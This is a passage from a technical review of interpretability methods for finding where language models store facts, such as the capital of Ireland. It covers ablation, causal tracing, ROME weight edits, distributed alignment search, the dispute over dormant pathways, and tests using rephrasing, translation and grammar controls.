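Because ablation can miss a neuron that has a backup, researchers also use other interventions. They can copy an activation into the model instead of removing one, or rewrite the model's weights and see whether the answer changes. These interventions measure different things.

| Method | What the researcher does | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Replaces an activation with an uninformative value | Does the model need it here? |
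| Restoring patch | Garbles the prompt, then puts the original activation back | Is it enough to restore the answer? |
| Swap between facts | Copies an activation from one fact's prompt into another's | Does the answer follow the activation? |
| Learned-direction swap | Trains a direction in the activations, then swaps only along it | Is there any direction along which the answer follows? |
| Weight edit | Changes the weights to produce a new answer | Can a change here rewrite the answer? |

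### Needed is not the same as enough

Neurons A and B from the previous section back each other up, so removing A alone lowers the probability of "Dublin" only from 62% to 61%. If a researcher instead garbles the word "Ireland", neither neuron activates and the probability falls to 2%. Restoring A's original activation then raises the probability to 61%. Neurons E and F, by contrast, must both be active for a later layer to produce "Dublin".

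| | A and B (either is enough) | E and F (both are necessary) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 62% | 62% |
| One neuron ablated | 61% | 2% |
| Prompt garbled | 2% | 2% |
| Prompt garbled, one neuron restored | 61% | 2% |

Ablation detects E and misses A, while restoration detects A and misses E. The two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

Swaps between facts need care when the component is a single neuron, because its output vector always points the same way. The Ireland neuron from the earlier example has an activation of 5 on prompts about Ireland and 0 elsewhere, so copying its value from the France prompt into the Ireland prompt switches the neuron off but cannot make it push the model towards "Paris".

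The opposite swap is more informative. On the France prompt, "Paris" leads "Dublin" by 6. Copying in the activation of 5 cuts the lead to 1 and raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.2% to 27%. Fragility would not explain this well, because many disturbances might stop the model from answering "Paris", but few would put "Dublin" in its place. The same swap on the constant neuron would have no effect.

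### Causal tracing

The best-known restoring patch for facts is causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. (They write of "neuron activations", but they restored whole vectors and not single neurons.) The method takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its internal states. The model answers "Seattle".
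2. Run it again with random noise added to the input vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary input vectors, and the model usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put one saved state back at one layer and token position. Let the later layers compute from there.

If $p$ is the probability of "Seattle" in each run, then

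$$\text{total effect} = p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues had expected states near the end of the prompt to matter, because the model produces its answer there, but the strong effect at the subject was new. It came mostly from MLP layers. Restoring their outputs at the subject recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

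Meng and colleagues then restored a state while holding the later MLP outputs at that position at their noisy values. States from the lowest layers no longer helped, while states from higher layers helped almost as much as before. The low-layer states must therefore act through the MLP layers in the middle of the model. They proposed that these middle layers identify the subject and add stored information about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

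Tracing can show that a state carries enough information to recover the answer, but this doesn't establish where the model stores the fact. Restoring all the input vectors for "The Space Needle" would recover the answer completely, because the noise changed only those vectors, even though they only identify the subject. The experiment with the MLP outputs is better evidence because it shows that the middle layers do some necessary processing after the model has read the subject's name.

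Tracing is also too coarse to reveal much about individual neurons. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, explain that researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once. They used five layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Five of its MLP layers contain about 82,000 neurons, so a large tracing effect there is very weak evidence about any one neuron.

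### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing the weights with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which alters the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model's output places the Space Needle in Paris. They treat the matrix as a memory in which the key is the pattern of activations across all the layer's neurons and the value is the layer's output. In Geva and colleagues' view, by contrast, each neuron has its own key.

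The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key, $k_*$. Put 50 short random openings before "Space Needle" and average the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token.
2. Find the value, $v_*$. Use gradient descent to find an output for the layer that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change the matrix $W$ so that the key produces the new value:

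$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records which activation patterns are common in Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the edit's effect on those patterns, which limits the damage to other facts.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations are 2 and 1 on the Space Needle, and that $C$ has no effect. ROME adds 2/5 of the required change to the first neuron's output vector and 1/5 to the second's. On the Space Needle, the layer's output then moves by 2 × 2/5 + 1 × 1/5 = 1 times the required change. A subject that activates only the second neuron, at 1, also gets a fifth of the change, as an unintended side effect. In GPT-2 XL, one edit can alter the output vectors of all 6,400 neurons in the layer, so a successful edit is no reason to credit any particular neuron.

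Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other editors on 7,500 false facts. One of these editors was the knowledge-neuron method of Dai and colleagues.

| | New answer beats the old one | Same test, other wordings | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token position. Edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, and carried over to other wordings best at layer 18. This roughly matched the tracing results, and they took it as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store facts. A harder test is whether such edits carry over to synonyms and reversed statements.

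### Does tracing predict where edits work?

That match was between averages. Hase and colleagues checked whether it held for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. If layer 6 stores one fact and layer 18 another, editing layer 6 should work better for the first. They applied ROME at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers and measured success by the probability of the new, false answer:

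$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

They measured tracing by the share of the lost probability that restoring a layer's window brought back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then calculated how much of the variance in rewrite scores they could predict:

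| Used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, the tracing effect added almost nothing to predictions of the rewrite score. These particular figures are less striking than they look, because nearly every edit succeeded, which makes a correlation hard to detect. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so "choice of layer" may mostly distinguish the last layer from the rest.

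The further experiments are more persuasive. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing procedures, and with edits that erased a fact, strengthened it, or changed the answer to what the model gives on the noisy prompt. In one variant, which they call Fact Forcing, the edit had to produce the right answer from a noisy prompt, as tracing does. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, but even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one. The main result also held when they located facts by zeroing internal states, a form of ablation.

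This refutes the common inference that a layer stores a fact if the fact is easy to edit there. The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can change the model's answer by outweighing the original one. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 could add 8 to the score of "Paris", and the model would then output "Paris" with layer 15's weights unchanged.

A layer could store a fact and still be hard to edit, so the poor editing results for knowledge neurons are only weak evidence that those neurons don't store facts. The results might reflect a poor editing method.

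Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing shows where states carry factual information. They also credit it with showing that the subject's last token matters, and ROME does work better there on average. They suggest that many layers could store any given fact, and that some happen to do so.

### Swapping along a learned direction

If many neurons share a fact, swapping one at a time will miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for a direction across all the neurons. In its simplest form it has one unit vector, $v$. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts, the swap replaces $h_B$ with

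$$h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

This swap gives the second prompt the first prompt's value along $v$ and leaves every other direction unchanged. The researcher freezes the model's weights and trains $v$ by gradient descent until the swap produces the desired answer, then tests it on new pairs of prompts. The interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the counterfactual answer.

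This training can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network of three neurons. On an input $x$, their activations are $x$, 0 and $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The network's output is therefore

$$0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot x = x$$

Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Neuron 2 could affect the output but is always zero. The input therefore affects the output only through neuron 3.

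A swap can also be made along a direction that mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally. Swapping along this direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping neuron 3 would give the same output. Here, the swap switches on neuron 2 because neuron 1 differs between the two runs. Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. Swapping neuron 1 or neuron 2 by itself doesn't change the output, so this particular illusion can't affect a swap of a single neuron.

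Real MLP layers allow many such mixtures. In GPT-2 Small, 3,072 activations feed into an output with 768 coordinates, so the output matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions in which the activations can vary without changing the layer's output. A direction can combine a null-space part that differs between prompts with a part that affects the output but that the model normally keeps constant. Patching along that direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second, which changes the output.

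Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using the name-copying task from the previous section. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong name each swap removed. A score above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
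|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the "disconnected part" is the part that the main name-copying heads can't read. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The direction in the MLP layer fails both, and swapping the entire layer even strengthened the right answer slightly. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding one is poor evidence that training put anything there.

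They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a learned direction in an MLP layer could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but swapping the layer's whole activation hardly changed the answer. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention almost stops working without its null-space part. That would explain the results of Hase and colleagues, since an edit can succeed at a layer that contributes nothing to the fact by opening a dormant pathway through it.

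### The dispute over dormant pathways

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as real facts about how networks represent information, and they object that the null-space test can reject a good explanation. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that neuron 3 carries the input to the output. But the neuron's own direction lies partly in the null space, and when Wu and colleagues removed that part, the swap raised the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, only 20% of its original effect.

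That figure depends on whether the direction is stretched back to unit length after removing its null-space part, which shortens it. Wu and colleagues left it short. If it is stretched, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5 again and neuron 3 passes. Stretching therefore removes the problem here, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the problem worse. Their broader objection still holds, because the misleading mixture of neurons 1 and 2 then passes too. Without stretching, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, more than neuron 3 does. The test therefore fails to separate neuron 3 from the mixture either way, though a network with only one output is an extreme case.

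Wu and colleagues also think the direction in MLP layer 8 was too weak to need explaining. It changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, while the model gets the original task right 91.6% of the time. They point out that if the right name's probability fell from 50.5% to 50.25%, this would count as removing about half of its lead. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three that each removed half the lead would together reverse it.

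Wu and colleagues object that, in the experiments on facts, each direction was trained and tested on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so it may have learned only to output the other prompt's answer. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find how a model represents locations, but it matters less for explaining ROME, which also fits its edit to one fact.

Makelov and colleagues have the better case about layer 8. Their strongest evidence, which doesn't depend on the null-space test, is that swapping all the layer's activations didn't push the model towards the other name. It should have done so if later heads used the layer to identify which name came first. They acknowledge that two parts of the layer might carry the information and cancel each other out, but a similar direction also exists in a layer of random weights, which makes that explanation less plausible.

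### When a swap leaves the natural range

Single-neuron swaps avoid the dormant-pathway problem, but they can still put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show this with a circle. Suppose that two activations, plotted against each other, always fall inside a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), both on its edge. Taking the first activation from one prompt and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is at a distance of

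$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$$

from the center and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that every possible swap stays inside the natural region only if the region contains every combination of the values that each activation can take. For a convex region, that means a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Neurons in a layer rarely vary so independently, so some swaps, like most ablations, will produce unnatural states.

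An unnatural state can be harmless. If the change lies in the next layer's null space, that layer's output does not change. Or later layers may respond only to whether an activation is positive. Replacing 3 with 0.2 then makes no difference, even if 0.2 never occurs alongside the other activations.

The harmful cases can look like successes. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, where the sign of $y$ determines the answer:

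$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On every natural input, $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and the answer, $y$, depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. One prompt gives (1, 1, 1, 1), so $y$ is 1. Another gives (3, 3, −1, −1), so $y$ is −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second prompt into the first gives 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which matches the second prompt's result. A researcher would naturally conclude that $h_2$ carries the answer. But copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ together leaves $y$ at 1, which shows that this conclusion is wrong. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but partial cancellation would still exaggerate a neuron's importance.

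In another of their examples, the researcher adds the average difference between two classes to a state from one of them. The network switches to the other class, as expected, but in one of the two cases the switch depends entirely on a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

Whether an intervention uses an unnatural route matters if researchers want to explain how the model normally recalls Dublin, but not if they only want to show that the intervention can control the answer. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how far their interventions depart from natural states outside the null space, and to repeat them in different contexts, because a departure that has no effect on one prompt may change the answer on another.

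### Planting a wrong pathway on purpose

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which swaps succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The simplest kind of planted unit has the activation

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP layer and $u$ is a direction. They set the threshold $b$ above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any of their test prompts. The unit therefore stays silent unless an intervention pushes the model past that point. In other versions, the pathway drove existing neurons instead of new ones.

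The models had to choose between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions, using patching, DAS and related methods to alter the residual stream at an earlier layer. They counted an intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism if it produced the desired answer but the answer flipped when they switched off the planted pathway.

They then tried to identify these cases without using the labels. One method measured how far the altered state was from the nearest natural one. Another reran the intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron at the final token within the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer's lead disappeared. A variant of this method first moved each later layer's activations onto a surface fitted to similar natural activations. The table gives the range of scores across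 models and tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Planted pathway | Distance from natural states | Confining later neurons | Fitting to natural activity, then confining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their natural range | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Every neuron stays in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was at best no help in telling genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. On the pronoun task it scored below 0.5 in every model, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking shift change the answer, while a genuine success often requires a larger one.

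The downstream test did much better when at least one neuron left its usual range. Part of that result was built in, because confining a planted silent unit to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They therefore treat the cases where every neuron stays in range, and only the combination of activations is unnatural, as the real test. Results in those cases were uneven, and no method worked reliably on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B. The scores are also somewhat noisy, since rerunning one GPT-2 experiment on a different graphics processor changed some of them by up to 0.21.

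DAS was especially prone to using the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. In GPT-2, adding a training penalty for unnatural downstream activity cut this share from nearly 100% to under 5%, with only a modest loss of successes. When they kept the penalty but also barred DAS from the directions the model really uses, it succeeded less often, and nearly all its remaining successes on the pronoun task still used the planted pathway.

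They also ran the downstream test on four unmodified models. In each, at most 0.8% of successes from standard patching and DAS depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. In Pythia-6.9B, they then used DAS to search for a new direction that avoided the original one and the main component of variation. None of the 2,232 resulting successes depended heavily on such neurons.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When DAS had to avoid the original direction in this model, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement and 12% to 14% on pronouns depended on out-of-range activity. These cases all occurred at the last token and involved ordinary neurons pushed unusually far, not dormant ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and later layers may respond to the confinement itself.

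The near-zero results for GPT-2 and Pythia help rule out only errors that involve out-of-range neurons. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to their planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of the cases where every neuron stayed in range.

### Which agreements count

Two methods that agree provide more evidence than one only if the same mistake is unlikely to fool both. Zeroing a neuron and scoring it with integrated gradients can be almost the same measurement, as the work on knowledge neurons showed. Success with DAS and success with ROME in the same MLP layer add little to each other, because a dormant pathway could produce both. These combinations are better:

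| Combination | Why agreement is informative |
|---|---|
| Mean ablation and a restoring patch | A backup hides a neuron from ablation but not from restoration. A neuron that needs a partner is hidden from restoration but not from ablation. |
| Ablation and copying the activation into another fact's prompt | General damage can remove "Dublin" from the Ireland prompt, but it rarely adds "Dublin" to the France prompt. |
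| A learned-direction swap and a swap of the whole layer | A dormant pathway can make the first work, but it has no effect on the second. |
| Any of these and a downstream test | An intervention that works through neurons far outside their usual range should lose its effect when the researcher confines them. |

For a single neuron, the first two combinations are less independent than they seem, because every intervention pushes along the same output vector. If later layers only added up their inputs, restoring the neuron would raise the score of "Dublin" by exactly as much as ablating it lowers the score. The tests differ only because the rest of the model is intact in one, garbled in another, and processing France in the third. Agreement between them is therefore good evidence that the neuron's effect doesn't depend on one particular state of the model, but a size-matched null is still needed.

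All the single-neuron methods also miss a fact spread thinly over many neurons. A researcher who suspects that a fact is stored this way should apply the same tests to groups of neurons, or use DAS in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend using it there because every earlier layer's contribution at that position has to pass through the residual stream.

A neuron that only amplifies "Dublin" could pass every single-neuron test, because copying its activation into a garbled prompt or the France prompt would also make "Dublin" more likely. To distinguish it from a neuron that supplies the answer, the researcher could remove the suspected earlier source of "Dublin" and let the neuron recompute its activation. The neuron should then stay active only if it computes the answer from "Ireland" and "capital".

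## Testing whether the neuron's job is the fact

A neuron can pass several of the earlier tests and still do a job that has little to do with the fact. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found an example in the small open model Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two lettered options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons mainly for how much zeroing them reduced the right letter's lead over the wrong one. Zeroing all 12 cut the lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the chosen neurons also cut the lead on rephrased questions and on ten new ones, where it fell by 24%.

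Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the lead barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so they could hardly have carried the answer to a particular question. These neurons are real examples of the constant neuron described earlier. They might help the model answer with a letter. Rephrasing the question couldn't reveal this, because every version asked for a letter.

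### The same fact in other words

Rephrasing is better at exposing the opposite problem, a neuron that matters for only one wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested how common this is, using facts from ParaRel and the models GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They selected knowledge neurons separately for each wording of a fact, then measured how often the same neurons recurred:

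$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons selected for at least two wordings}}{\text{neurons selected for any wording}}$$

Suppose one wording selects neurons 1 to 4, another selects 3 to 6, and another selects 4, 7, 8 and 9. Of the nine neurons selected, only 3 and 4 appear more than once, so the score is 2/9, or 0.22. The measure is lenient because a neuron doesn't have to appear for every wording.

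Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. They selected neurons with three methods, and 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B were inconsistent under all three. With Dai and colleagues' method, the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8B had an average score of 0.03. Even the "consistent" ones averaged only 0.16, so most of their neurons also appeared for just one wording.

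The researchers then erased facts by setting the selected neurons' weights to zero. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B, where higher scores are better and the last column shows general damage:

| Facts and neurons erased | Erased for the same wording | Erased for other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons from one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
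| Inconsistent facts, neurons from one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons from all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons with steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For an inconsistent fact, erasing the neurons identified from one wording almost never erased the answer to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons identified from every wording did erase the answers, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and damaged many unrelated answers.

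Chen and colleagues propose replacing the usual assumption that a fact has its own few neurons. Under their alternative, query localization, the neurons depend on the query as well as the fact, and attention selects which of them the model uses. To test the role of attention, they weakened the strongest attention links for a query. The activations of that query's neurons fell, while those of neurons selected for other wordings barely changed.

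There is strong evidence that the selected neurons vary with the wording, but noise in the selection methods could explain it. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, which Zhao and colleagues found to be a noisy guide to single neurons in newer models. A method that picks neurons partly by chance will pick different ones for each wording. Those neurons will still affect the prompt used to choose them, because that is how they were found, but they will have little effect on other prompts, which is also the pattern that query localization predicts.

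The last row of the table gives some support to the noise explanation. For that row, the researchers favored neurons whose scores were high on average and varied little between wordings. Erasing these neurons worked about as well on other wordings as it did for the consistent facts. So many "inconsistent" facts may have neurons shared across wordings that the one-wording selection missed. But the researchers chose the neurons using all of a fact's wordings, so this test is partly circular too.

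Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the selection after a change that shouldn't matter, such as adding an unrelated sentence before the question. If the list of neurons changes as much as it does when the question is reworded, the wording is probably not the cause.

The attention experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. At the end of "The capital of Ireland is", information about "Ireland" can reach a neuron only through attention. Weakening that link should therefore reduce the neuron's activation whether attention is selecting among stored copies of the fact or only delivering the country's name.

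### Aliases and other languages

Yona and colleagues found much more stable neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, their search usually led to the same neuron when they misspelled or rephrased Obama's name. The top neuron was similarly stable when they replaced the FBI's full name with its acronym, and when they wrote "Paris" in other languages. These are three case studies, but they show that some neurons respond to more than a particular string of letters.

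The researchers also replaced the name with a placeholder, in questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?" They gave X a vector averaged over many entities and switched on the neuron for one entity. They did this for 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. A right answer appeared among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for a different entity. They tuned the strength of the intervention for each entity, which somewhat inflates the 63.3% figure.

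This is good evidence that the neuron's job is to identify the subject. A neuron that represents Ireland, for example, helps with many facts about Ireland, so it would pass any test that only rephrased a question about one of them. Stability across wordings is necessary for a neuron to store a fact, but it isn't enough to show that the neuron does.

Translation is a harder test than paraphrase because almost every token changes. It works best on a capital whose name also changes, such as Vienna, which is "Vienne" in French and "Wien" in German. "Dublin" is the same word in English, French and German, so a neuron that merely raises the score of that word could pass in all three.

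Failing a translation test is weaker evidence, because a neuron could store the English version of a fact and have no role in the German one. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) compared the 50 most active factual neurons in different languages and found that models share some facts between languages and store others separately. But *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) reports neurons, many of them in the last few layers, where a single edit changes a fact in every language tested. For facts like those, it seems fair to expect a neuron that stores the fact to pass the translation test.

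### Synonyms, reversals and consequences

Niu and colleagues argued that simple paraphrases are too easy a test of whether an intervention has reached a fact, so they added two more tests. If someone edits a model to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If they edit it to answer that a lawyer treats a toothache, it should give the same answer for "tooth pain".

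They applied these tests to ROME, the method that rewrites a fact by changing one MLP layer. The original prompt produced the new answer at least 96% of the time, but the edits often failed to carry over:

| Test | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 52% | 58% |
| Reversed statement, two relations | 24% and 25% | 33% and 34% |

The synonym test changes a person's field of work, for example from philosophy to linguistics, and checks whether the model then calls that person a linguist. In one example, the edited GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

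The synonym results are more damaging than the reversal results. A reversed statement tests something different, because the model has to start from "Rome" and produce a country. "Rome is the capital of" also already has a true answer, Italy, which the edit would have to override to pass.

The reversed test is even less informative for ablation. A neuron that responds to "Ireland" and "capital" and pushes the output toward "Dublin" may never activate on "Dublin is the capital of". Removing it would then not hurt performance on the reversed question, even though the neuron stored the fact in one direction. If removing it hurts performance in both directions, that is strong evidence that the neuron's job is to store the fact, provided that it doesn't respond to everything about Ireland.

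Another test is to ask about a consequence of the fact. Yao and colleagues (2023), cited by Niu and colleagues, give the example of editing a model to say that the engineer Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College. The model should then say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple paraphrases.

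For the Dublin neuron, a researcher could ask which river flows through Ireland's capital. The intact model has to be able to answer, and small models often can't. Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each combine two facts and gave them to three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model got nearly all the separate facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. A model might also associate "Ireland" with "Liffey" directly, without using "Dublin". It would then still answer correctly after the ablation, even if the neuron did store the capital.

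### Grammar as a control

If a method for finding facts works just as well on something that isn't a fact, its success is weaker evidence about facts. Niu and colleagues therefore applied Dai and colleagues' method for selecting neurons to grammar. They blanked out "those" in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and looked for the BERT neurons that made "those" more likely than "that".

The search repeatedly found two neurons. One, in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers, appeared for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun. The other, in the eleventh, appeared for most pairings with "this" or "that". Neither appeared for words of the opposite grammatical number. To get two to five neurons, the researchers had to require agreement among 62% to 78% of prompts for the different grammar tests, and among 52% to 81% for a selection of factual relations. By this measure, grammar was about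 as easy to localize as facts, and the neurons for both were mostly in the top layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including plural words the researchers hadn't used in the search, such as "several" and "both". It also made "scattered" less likely. That word isn't plural, since English allows "scattered rioting", but writers use it more often with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words tend to occur together, a pattern that overlaps heavily with the grammatical rule.

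Testing for a fact requires an equivalent of "scattered", a word that often appears near the answer but isn't part of the fact. If ablating the Dublin neuron also lowers the scores of "Guinness" and "Joyce" in sentences unrelated to capitals, the neuron probably promotes words associated with Dublin. A researcher who measures only the score of "Dublin" would miss this.

Suppressing the neurons rarely changed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong word. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8% on the most affected test, and by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three others. Editing facts through knowledge neurons was also unreliable. Niu and colleagues cite results from Yao and colleagues in which it succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

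### Patterns of expression, or knowledge?

Niu and colleagues think MLP weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their reasons are that few choices changed, the results were sensitive to words that merely occur together, and edits did not carry over to synonyms and reversed statements.

Someone who believes in knowledge neurons could reply that this sets a demanding standard for knowledge. Many people can recall the next line of a song but not the previous one, and we still say they know the song. A model also learns its facts from which words occur together, so a neuron that reflects such patterns could still hold knowledge.

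The small number of changed choices is also weaker evidence than it seems. BERT got every example right on the most affected test, so it may have scored the right word well above the wrong one. Ablating a neuron that really contributed could then shrink that margin without changing the choice. The result counts against the idea that the neuron is the only source of the answer, but few people would defend that idea for grammar.

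Finding grammar and facts in similar places also does not rule out that they are stored there. Niu and colleagues suggest that the two could share a mechanism, and that mechanism could be storage.

Their case is much stronger against the narrower claim that these neurons hold a fact in a form that doesn't depend on how someone expresses it. The toothache example and the results of Chen and colleagues are both evidence against this claim. When reporting ablations, it seems better to say which wordings an effect covers than to use the word "knowledge". For example, researchers can check the claim that "this neuron supports the answer in English statements that name the country first".

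### When zeroing the neurons helps

Balogh's work on the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small is the clearest evidence that the selection method can pick neurons with a different job. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for 16 to 19 of his 20 factual prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

When he zeroed the top 20 neurons, the right answer's probability rose by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed on two, and fell by 2.1 points on one, so the average rise did not come from a few unusual prompts. If the neurons had been supplying the answers, the probability should have fallen on most prompts.

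Balogh calls their job routing. In one example about astronauts landing in 1969, the model already favored "moon" before the last MLP layer. Five neurons in the last layer then pushed it towards common words such as "the", others suppressed wrong candidates, and the rest of the layer brought "moon" back. Removing neurons that push towards "the" would help a factual answer. They still seem useful on ordinary text, where "the" is often right. Zeroing 20 neurons from the routing system he describes raised perplexity by 2.1%.

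This result is puzzling because a high positive integrated-gradients score means that zeroing that neuron alone lowers the answer's probability. The probability could rise if the ranking used the size of each score and ignored its sign, or if the neurons interact strongly. If the ranking ignored the sign, many of these neurons would not count as knowledge neurons under Dai and colleagues' rule, which keeps only large positive scores.

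Balogh also studied only one layer of one small model, used 20 prompts for this test, and found no comparable structure in the other 11 layers. When he copied the neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's, the capital didn't transfer, but he tried only five pairs and treats this as a consistency check. In BERT, Dai and colleagues found that facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, the opposite of what Balogh found. Balogh's results are a good reason to check whether the same neurons appear for unrelated facts, but they don't show that knowledge neurons in general are routing neurons.

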